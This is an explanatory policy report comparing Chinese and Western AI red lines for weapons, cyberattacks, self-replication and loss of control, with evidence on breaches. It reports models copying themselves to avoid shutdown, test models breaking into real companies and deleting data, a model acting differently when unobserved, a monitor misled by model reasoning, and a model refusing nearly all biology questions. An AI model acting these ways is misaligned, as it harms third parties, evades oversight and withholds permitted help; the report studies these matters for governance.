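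Legislation has begun to fill some of these gaps. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, including their thresholds, and to comply with it. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice agree to define measurable levels of risk. A company in California can still choose a lenient threshold or revise a strict one, but ignoring a threshold while it is in the company's framework may be illegal.

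A government can also overrule a company's judgement without a published threshold of its own. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, although Anthropic had evidently thought its safeguards were good enough.

Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three would require well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop simultaneously on identical terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Two years earlier, in 2024, each had promised to stop alone if necessary.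 The Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had yet to publish a threshold at which they would stop.

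## Do the Chinese and Western texts draw the same lines?

The Chinese and Western texts name many of the same dangers, but they rarely set the same limits. The table below compares them for six of these dangers. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* contains no specific limits, so its column uses the organisers' examples. For Western company policy, the table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares with rival companies' policies.

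The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025, including social scoring and manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with other parts of the Act. Signatories must look for "systemic risks", and the Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that they must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

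| Danger | Beijing statement | Global Call examples | Seoul ministers | EU Act and code | OpenAI | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | No substantial help with design; no breach of the conventions | No deployment of AI that helps develop them | Severe risk if AI meaningfully helps non-state actors | Systemic risk | Thresholds for help to novices and to experts | Red lines |
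| Cyberattack | No AI able to carry out very costly attacks by itself | No uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt infrastructure | Not named as a severe risk | Systemic risk | Thresholds for automating attacks | Red line |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | Neither without human approval and assistance | Neither without human authorisation | Severe risk if AI copies or adapts itself without approval | Part of loss of control | Thresholds for self-improvement; replication under study | Tested as separate risks |
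| Deception and loss of control | No consistent deception about the other lines; no undue power-seeking | No AI that people cannot shut down | Severe risk if AI evades oversight | Systemic risk | Under study | Red line |
| Manipulation | Nothing | No manipulation of large populations | Only as a way to evade oversight | Systemic risk; some techniques banned | Outside the framework | Red line |
| Surveillance and impersonation | Nothing | No social scoring, mass surveillance or AI posing as human | Nothing | Social scoring and some biometric uses banned; chatbots must disclose what they are | Nothing | No red line |

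The widest gap in the table is over surveillance, and it does not divide China from the West. The Beijing scientists leave surveillance out, but so do the Seoul ministers, who represented mostly Western governments and their allies, and OpenAI, an American company. All three were thinking about what a powerful model might do or help a criminal to do. EU lawmakers and the Global Call's organisers, who include it, also thought about what governments and companies might do with ordinary models.

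### The framework from Shanghai

The most detailed Chinese text is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Its first version came out in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai added a companion for open-weight models, which anyone can download, titled *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Both documents are guidance for developers, so helping to write the second does not bind Z.ai to anything.

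In version 2.0, red lines are "unacceptable outcomes", and yellow lines are early warnings that a developer should strengthen its safeguards. The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. They are less absolute than the Beijing ones, because a developer whose model crosses one should suspend the release "pending re-evaluation" and keep reducing the risk until it is acceptable. They therefore work much like the intolerable-risk thresholds that companies promised at Seoul.

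The resemblance is partly deliberate. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), an earlier paper from the laboratory, presents the yellow line as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's. The "law" is the principle that safety should improve as fast as capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of the two.

A developer decides whether a model has crossed a line by considering three things together. The deployment environment is where and how people use the model, and with what oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible, especially one the harm could not happen without. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues add a fourth consideration, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.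 A model crosses the line when the first three together exceed what the society can absorb. There is no formula for this, and the authors recommend a "holistic judgment" rather than a separate test for each part.

A model that is very good at troubleshooting failed virology experiments might be in the yellow zone if its developer offers it only to hospital researchers, checks their identities and monitors what they ask. If the developer publishes it for download, a skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish it for people who couldn't have removed them. The developer therefore has to judge the model by the most that a well-resourced team could get out of it. If every DNA manufacturer then started screening its orders, attackers would find the model's advice harder to use, and the model might drop back below the red line.

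Including resilience is sensible as risk analysis, but it makes a red line harder to share between countries. Stuart Russell and his co-authors wanted red lines to apply the same way everywhere. In this framework, the line depends on "the receiving society", and a downloadable model reaches every society with an internet connection. A cautious developer would judge by the least prepared country and might never publish a frontier model. A developer that judged by its own country's defences could publish much more, and both could say they had followed the framework.

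The result of the assessment is one of three zones.

| Zone | What a developer should do with an ordinary model | What changes if the model is open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Release it with standard safeguards | Publish it in full, after checking that modified versions would also be acceptable |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and get authorisation; check users' identities, filter requests and monitor use | Release it in stages or only to vetted users, because filters and monitoring do not survive a download |
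| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend the release; if the model is already public, rely on platforms and other outside defences |

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how a staged release might work. In August 2026 the company, citing risks of misuse, let vetted security partners test the model first. It then widened access online, and published the model itself only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't reduce what a criminal can do with the model afterwards. Tse and colleagues think that removing hazardous material from the training data is a longer-lasting safeguard than most, though a user can still supply the missing information.

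In July 2025 Liu and colleagues applied the laboratory's framework to other developers' recent models, testing for seven kinds of risk, and put none in the red zone. Every model was in the green zone for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, and most were there for self-replication and deception, apart from some reasoning models. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. On biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. This was the least certain result, and it was not updated in version 1.5 of the study, in February 2026, which covered only five of the other risks. By August 2026 Concordia AI was reporting from its separate monitoring project that several models had crossed a "key threshold", according to a headline in the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, by Wagner and Lindblad.

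### One model under seven texts

Biological weapons are the best test of agreement, because they are the one danger that every text covers. Suppose a company gives 200 biology students a harmless laboratory task that resembles making a known pathogen. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the company's new model. Ten students succeed in the first group and twenty in the second. The company wants to sell online access to the model, behind filters that its testers have failed to bypass.

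The table adds Anthropic's policy to the six texts above, because Anthropic has written separately about known and new weapons.

| Text | Whose ability counts | How much help is too much | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Any "actors" | "Substantially" more ability to design a weapon | No such system should exist |
| Global Call example | Anyone | No amount given | No deployment |
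| Seoul ministers | Non-state actors | "Meaningfully assist" | Nothing yet; ministers planned to propose thresholds |
| EU code of practice | Malicious actors | "Significantly" lower barriers or greater impact | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level or do not proceed |
| OpenAI, lower threshold | Novices | "Meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021 | Adequate safeguards before release |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly help" | Filters, access controls and security |
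| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Whoever can realistically get and use the model | Depends on capability, users and setting together | Restrict the release (yellow) or suspend it (red) |

The company could probably sell access under most of these texts. OpenAI and Anthropic would treat a doubling of the students' success as a reason for strong safeguards, which the filters appear to provide. A signatory to the EU code would have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable. Under the Shanghai framework, the model would probably be in the yellow zone. The Seoul ministers would have a risk to discuss but no agreed threshold to apply. Only the Beijing scientists and the Global Call's organisers would object to the sale however good the filters were. The Beijing wording would rule out the model even if it stayed in the laboratory.

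Even this assumes that the difference between ten students and twenty is large enough to matter, and none of the texts gives a number. American developers have at least agreed on a description, with the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reporting a consensus on models that significantly help non-experts create biological threats, compared with other resources. But Anterola and colleagues call the companies' agreement "only textual". They quote Anthropic as admitting that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes its threshold for known weapons. Anthropic also conceded that, if its threshold for new weapons was taken literally, many models already gave "significant help". In May 2026, it rewrote that threshold to fit the danger it had in mind. A foreign government is unlikely to find such wording easier to apply than the company that wrote it.

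The texts also cover different parts of the work. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it as a weapon, delivering it and avoiding detection. An attacker has to succeed at each in turn, so the overall chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

where each p is the chance of passing that stage after passing the earlier ones. Say that a novice has a 50 percent chance of making a workable plan, a 10 percent chance of preparing the weapon and, to keep the sum simple, no trouble with the rest. The overall chance is 5 percent. A model that guarantees a good plan raises it to 10 percent, as does a model that is useless at planning but doubles the chance at the preparation stage. The two are equally dangerous, yet only the first clearly helps someone "design" a weapon, the word in the Beijing statement.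 The second would cross that line only through the clause on the weapons conventions. Anthropic's wording, which covers making or obtaining a weapon and using it, catches both.

They estimate the expected harm by multiplying this chance by the number of attacks attempted each year and the casualties from a successful one. Thresholds about novices mainly guard against more people trying, and thresholds about experts mainly guard against worse pathogens, so a company could meet one and still leave much of the danger unaddressed. Anterola and colleagues hoped to derive a common minimum threshold from this calculation but concluded that the evidence on biology was too limited to set a number. One of them works at CeSIA, which helped organise the Global Call, so even people who want a shared limit do not think they can yet say where it should be.

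Small changes to the example separate the texts further.

If the company publishes the model for download, its filters no longer matter. Under the Shanghai framework, the company would have to hold the model to a lower capability threshold and perhaps suspend the release. It would also struggle to meet OpenAI's and Anthropic's conditions, because users can often undo safety training with a small number of examples. The result under the Beijing text would not change, because that text does not take filters into account.

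A rival may already have published an equally helpful model. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a new open-weight model with what is already available, and they consider the added risk minimal if it only repeats abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, so the rival's release would not change its result. A company in Beijing and one in San Francisco could therefore run the same trial, get the same twenty successes and reach opposite conclusions. To limit drift in the baseline, Tse and colleagues ask developers to review from time to time whether many small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

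Who uses the model matters just as much. A model that is no use to students but greatly speeds up the work of a government weapons laboratory would cross the Beijing line, which makes no exception for governments. It would not be a severe risk under the Seoul ministers' wording or meet OpenAI's threshold for novices. At least before the May revision, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covered teams with moderate resources and expert backing, and required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The EU code refers to malicious actors, a term governments do not use for their own scientists.

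The texts also differ on what happens after a threshold is crossed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic has promised to keep its filters, access controls and security in place at the weapons thresholds whatever its competitors do. The first version of the Shanghai framework listed "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" as a red line. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes how crossing a red line in that version could lead to limits on developing the model as well as releasing it. The Shanghai framework is stricter on paper, but Anthropic has at least promised to follow its own policy.

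### Other limits that sound alike

The texts disagree similarly about cyberattacks. A model that only writes malicious code for a criminal passes the Beijing test, but it could still be a systemic risk under the EU code if it makes sophisticated attacks much easier.

Red lines can differ as much between two American companies as between two countries. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two attempts out of ten. OpenAI declared that the model had reached its "High" threshold, added safeguards and set up a programme giving trusted users more access. The same month, the British government's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six attempts out of ten. That was also "High" by OpenAI's definition, but as Anterola and colleagues point out, Anthropic's safety policy had no cyber threshold.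 Anthropic voluntarily limited the model's release anyway. If both companies had accepted the minimum threshold the researchers propose, which is any completed attack within a fixed computing budget, the same test would have triggered safeguards at both.

The texts use different criteria for self-improvement. The Beijing scientists base their line on whether a human approved and assisted, while OpenAI bases its thresholds on how much faster the research goes. OpenAI's lower threshold is a model as useful to each of its researchers as a capable mid-career engineer. If AI agents wrote nearly all the code for their successor while staff approved each stage and helped where needed, they would not cross the Beijing line however fast the work went, but they could easily pass OpenAI's threshold. The Shanghai researchers test for "uncontrolled" AI research, which is closer to the Beijing criterion.

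The Shanghai framework covers more kinds of loss of control than the Beijing statement does. AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, includes "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually stop supervising their AI systems. A small example would be a hospital whose doctors approve every AI diagnosis without reading it. This would not cross any of the Beijing statement's red lines, because the AI systems would not have deceived anyone or sought power.

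Manipulation is the most misleading match in the table. The EU code and the Shanghai framework both treat it as a major risk and are concerned with large-scale persuasion, but whether persuasion is harmful is partly a political judgement. A chatbot might talk to millions of people, tell them honestly that it is an AI, and argue very effectively for replacing the government. A European regulator might consider this legal campaigning, provided the chatbot did not deceive or secretly target anyone, while a Chinese regulator would almost certainly consider it a threat to public order. The Chinese regulator might not object if the same chatbot argued for keeping the government. The two regulators could agree on how persuasive the model was, perhaps even using the Shanghai laboratory's tests, and still disagree about what to do with it.

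### What the shared list leaves out

The dangers that appear in texts from both sides are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. State surveillance, censorship and helping a leader seize power are not among them. The Shanghai framework's categories make these hard to add because AI45Lab traces misuse to "external malicious actors", a term that does not cover a police ministry using AI under its own country's laws.

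The omission suits Beijing but also excludes one of its main concerns. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on "information content", which runs through China's official framework for AI safety standards. Chinese rules already require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The shared list covers neither a model's answers about Tiananmen Square, which the Party would treat as a safety problem, nor the censorship of those answers, which Europeans might treat as one.

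Western governments have their own reasons to avoid a red line on surveillance. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it lets police use live facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. The Seoul ministers' statement does not mention surveillance, even though China did not sign it. Military uses are also missing from many of the texts. The World Internet Conference report calls them an important part of AI safety governance but excludes them from its scope.

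These gaps may make agreement possible. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 despite disagreeing about elections, censorship and much else, but they would not have signed a treaty that also covered those subjects. An engineered virus would infect people in both Shanghai and Chicago, whatever each country's policy on surveillance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies similar reasoning to risk thresholds, which it describes as an "area of mutual interest" that companies and governments might share even with competitors.

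The other reading is that the two sides have agreed only where they had nothing to argue about. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so condemning that requires no concession. A promise on surveillance would require a government to change its own conduct. Many people outside the small IDAIS circle would also be reluctant to drop surveillance from the discussion. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that participants in a closed Athens meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries included human rights and justice among the areas that need red lines.

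The first reading is more convincing for biological weapons. A limit is worth having if somebody has to give something up to respect it, even if it doesn't settle what divides the two governments. A strict limit on AI help with biological weapons would take away part of Chinese developers' business in downloadable models and might delay American developers by months. The second reading is more convincing where the wording exempts governments. For example, a cyberattack rule that applied only to criminals would leave out state hackers, and Washington and Beijing worry most about each other's.

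Some of the omissions also do not reflect real disagreements. The Global Call's organisers would ban AI that passes for a human, the EU requires chatbots to disclose what they are, and China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The two sides could probably add a modest disclosure rule to the shared list without much trouble. The Beijing statement most likely omits one because the scientists were writing about catastrophes and did not consider a chatbot passing for a human to be one.

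## Can anyone tell when a red line has been crossed?

The Beijing scientists wanted each of their red lines to have a test before any AI model came close to crossing it. The line on power-seeking is still too vague to test, but researchers have since collected evidence on copying, self-improvement, cyberattacks and weapons. Some models have probably already crossed several of these limits if the wording is taken literally, though people who read it more generously can deny this.

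### Copying

In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing meeting, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that AI had crossed the replication line. They tested two models that anyone could download, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They gave each model software for operating a computer, told it to replicate itself and left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate copy, able to do the same things as the original, was running at the end. Alibaba's model succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Meta's in five. Neither model ever refused. In one of the failed trials, the system shut down its own model by mistake while trying to fix a fault.

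In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, which tested 32 systems ten times each. Eleven copied themselves at least once, and the smallest of these could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10 percent of trials for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. In a separate scenario, some systems working on an unrelated task detected a plan to shut them down and copied themselves to another machine without being instructed to.

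OpenAI and Google had reported that their own, stronger models posed little risk of self-replication. The results conflict partly because the companies tested the separate skills a model would need, while the Fudan team tested the whole task. But the Fudan task was easier in one way, because each system had access to its own files and a computer it was allowed to use. A model such as OpenAI's runs on the company's servers and cannot normally reach its own files, so the Fudan researchers left such models out.

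The Fudan team's claim that the eleven systems crossed the Beijing line is defensible on the wording, but it depends on how one reads the phrase "explicit human approval and assistance". In the main trials a human explicitly ordered the copy, so there was no breach if approval alone is enough. On the strict reading a human must also assist, and nobody did so during the trials, so the copying was a breach. A sceptic could reply that the researchers had assisted beforehand by supplying the files, hardware and tools. However, the line concerns what a system is *able* to do, and one that can copy itself on request can presumably do it unasked.

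The second Fudan study is less convincing as evidence of the danger the wording was meant to prevent, a model that escapes, finds money for computers and keeps ahead of the people trying to delete it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, rates the study as "weakly plausible" evidence that models can replicate autonomously. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Black and colleagues, which tested many of the component tasks and found that models fell short. Neither study showed a model sustaining itself against realistic obstacles. Both are also old for this field, and if the Fudan trend has held, the open models of late 2026 would do much better on the same test.

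Two benchmarks from September 2025 are meant to measure more than success or failure. *SOCK* (2025) grades how far a model gets in copying itself and persisting. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gives AI agents ordinary jobs, such as spreading work evenly across servers, and records whether they decide to copy themselves along the way. The second test is closer to how unwanted copying might begin in a company, but the Beijing wording is harder to apply to it, because an engineer who puts an agent in charge of the servers has arguably approved whatever copies the job requires.

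### Self-improvement

The same red line forbids AI systems from improving themselves, or building equally capable ones, without human approval and assistance. The best evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff saw performance data on unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

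The human researchers' work must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from better ideas and partly from more computing power, and growth in computing power has not sped up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For total progress to double from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, ideas must contribute three, so they must arrive three times as fast.

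Ideas in turn need both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the two matter equally:

speed of finding ideas = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If only labour increases, it has to grow ninefold to triple the rate of new ideas. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine, then raises her guess to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. These figures all depend on rough assumptions, but even the low end would be an enormous change in how AI research is done.

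Yet AI could take over most of a laboratory's research without crossing the Beijing line. At first, the researchers might approve ten experiments a day and help to run them. A year later, AI agents might design and run a hundred a day, which the researchers approve in a batch after reading a summary. The year after that, the agents might run ten thousand a day, with the researchers signing off once a week. Research gets faster at each stage, and a human has still explicitly approved it. The researchers assist less and less, but the signatories did not say how much human assistance they required.

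Under the strict reading, an agent that improves even a small model without help could be in breach. Any laboratory that uses agents for research has probably let that happen many times, so there would be constant breaches, whereas under the other reading there might be none even when AI was doing nearly all the work.

Anthropic's threshold is based on the speed of progress instead. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. This threshold is numerical but hard to measure. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies.

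In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in a private version that it had plausibly exceeded 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Few scientists would claim that such data can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

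Cotra thinks the threshold has already been crossed. Anthropic first wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version dated 10 November, it said it had met it, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

### Cyberattacks

The Beijing line on cyberattacks covers systems able to "autonomously execute" attacks that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". In 2026, several companies discovered that their models had broken into real computers during tests. Anthropic has published the most detail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, describes four cases in which Anthropic told a model to break into a fictional target in a simulation that was supposed to have no internet access. Because of a configuration error,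 the model could reach the internet.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped when it realised they were real |
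| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task |

The attacks were clearly autonomous. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work without a human taking part, and although people had ordered an attack, nobody had chosen these victims. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions.

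The condition about financial losses is harder to judge. Anthropic's summary of the four incidents doesn't give the cost of the damage, and the Beijing scientists didn't specify an amount. Deleted records and a breached database cost money to deal with, but probably less than the scientists had in mind. The cost was almost certainly far below the billion dollars that California uses as its figure for a catastrophe.

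But the line concerns ability, and a model that can enter a company's systems can do much worse than these models did. Marks & Spencer, the British retailer, estimated that an intrusion by human attackers in April 2025 cost it about £300 million. The incidents involving these models, together with Mythos Preview's success in the simulated attack on a company network, make it likely that the best models of 2026 have crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks. The Beijing scientists made no exception for safeguards, though Anthropic could fairly reply that it had removed the usual ones for the tests and that its newest monitors reliably catch this behaviour.

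The word "autonomously" also excludes most of the harm people now do with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and attempted biological misuse. In these cases, people used the model as a tool.

### Weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public experiment on biology, tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for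 dangerous questions switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. By that measure the models didn't help, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. But the participants with AI did better at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded against 55 percent, and they got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6.

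So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a serious effect. Even if ten people with AI had succeeded, twice the rate of the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling from such a low rate, the researchers would have needed roughly 250 to 300 people in each group, which is a lot to put in a laboratory for eight weeks. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the companies had replaced the models.

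Anthropic's assessments of its later models are much less reassuring. Its policy sets a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new weapons.

| Model, 2026 | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Reached | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Reached | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
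| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Already reached by earlier models | Not reached |

The trial and the table are consistent. The models are more than a year apart, and a company that treats a model as dangerous may be acting out of caution rather than on proof. The trial also measured whether people could carry out laboratory work, whereas the Beijing line concerns the ability to "design" a weapon, which doesn't require hands-on laboratory skill.

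In the June document, Anthropic came close to admitting a breach of the Beijing line. It wrote that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The Beijing scientists had opposed any system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design such weapons. The two phrases seem to mean much the same thing. Yet the model had not reached the higher level under Anthropic's own threshold, which, the company explained in September, requires a model to replace rare experts.

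The evidence on Mythos 5.2 shows how much judgement is involved. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an exercise in which teams used the model for a demanding project on viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said that without it they could not have finished in the 16 hours available. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from about eight for an earlier model. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A regulator would worry if it judged the model by time saved, but not if it judged by whether the plan would work. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but calls such decisions "a function of vibes" and complains that nobody has said what result would have changed the conclusion.

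### Why a breach is easy to miss

More exact wording would settle some of these problems but create others. If governments banned any model that raised beginners' success in a trial above 20 percent, everyone would know where the line was, but a model that raised it to 19 percent would still be allowed. The result would also depend on which beginners the developer recruited and how long it gave them.

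Tests tend to understate what a model can do, because a failure may only mean that the tester used the model badly. The Fudan team got weaker models to do what OpenAI and Google thought was still out of reach, using broadly the same methods with a somewhat better planning routine. Hong and colleagues found that their participants struggled to get accurate answers from the models, but more skilled or patient users might have got further with the same tools.

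The Mythos 5 incident complicates the worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. The model was on the real internet but kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outsider would see its answers.

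Anthropic has since built a simulated copy of the episode. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would act in a real one.

Developers can also misread the evidence. When Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. By September it had decided that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and it regretted relying on what they had written. One of its automatic monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, made the same mistake and would have let the Mythos 5 attack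 pass. The Beijing line on deception includes the word "consistently", so one misjudgement that lasted two months probably doesn't cross it.

It can also take months to discover a problem. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. The company's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed it, and the company then searched 481 million. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic may therefore have been past that threshold for nearly four months while telling the public that it was not.

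### Warnings, margins and the burden of proof

Supporters of red lines have an answer to most of this, which is that nobody should be steering by the red line itself. An early-warning threshold leaves time to react. How far below the red line it has to be depends on how fast models improve and how long people take to respond:

gap ≥ improvement per month × months needed to test and respond

Suppose models gain two points a month on a test of dangerous ability, and a developer needs five months to test a model and strengthen its safeguards. The warning then has to come at least ten points below the red line. If AI doubles the pace of improvement, the warning has to come at least twenty points below it, or the developer has to respond in half the time. METR's finding therefore matters for every red line, not only the one on self-improvement, because a warning threshold that left enough time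 in 2025 may now leave half as much.

With a safety margin, a company does not have to find the exact point at which a question becomes dangerous. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology because, as it later explained, skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. This also deprived ordinary biologists of a useful tool. By November, Anthropic was releasing one model under two names, with strict safeguards for the public and looser ones for approved organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). These measures do not help with models that people can download.

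The third answer is to make developers prove that a model is safe, as the Beijing scientists wanted, so that doubt counts against release. METR's reviews give some idea of what this would involve. In May 2026, METR judged that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. Under such a rule, a regulator could have refused permission at that point, whereas METR could only publish its criticism. METR also depends on companies for access, so its reviews work best with developers who want to be checked.

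Placing the burden of proof on developers does not remove the uncertainty, though. Tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, so a regulator would have to accept some doubt, and the dispute over what counts as "substantial" would become a dispute over what counts as adequate proof.

### What one government could check about another

All the evidence so far comes from developers, evaluators they invited, or researchers testing models anyone can download. A rival government would have less evidence.

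| Limit | What a foreign government could see from outside | What it would need access for |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | How downloadable models behave in its own tests | Whether a closed model can reach its own files |
| Self-improvement | New data centres and the pace of public releases | Unreleased models, and records of who approved each training run |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on its own networks, though often not who or what launched them | What a closed model can do without its safeguards |
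| Weapons | How much help downloadable models give | The same for closed models |
| Deception | Very little | Records of how a model behaved in tests and in use |

At present this favours the United States. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models, so American officials can test them without permission, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Chinese researchers can test the models that Meta and others have published, as the Fudan team did, but the strongest American models are closed, so they cannot examine the files of Claude Mythos or GPT-6.2 Astra.

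A breach of a red line on self-improvement would be the hardest to detect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had not sped up in general. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. Even METR, which Anthropic had invited in, could not publish most of the evidence that persuaded it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed the majority of the most informative evidence to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that withholds this information from its American competitors will not show it to a Chinese inspector.

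Researchers who work on verification have therefore concentrated on chips, which are easier to count. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or a hidden data centre. Some, such as satellite pictures, electricity use and customs data, need no cooperation. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers need the other side's consent, and other methods depend on chips that report their own location or activity.

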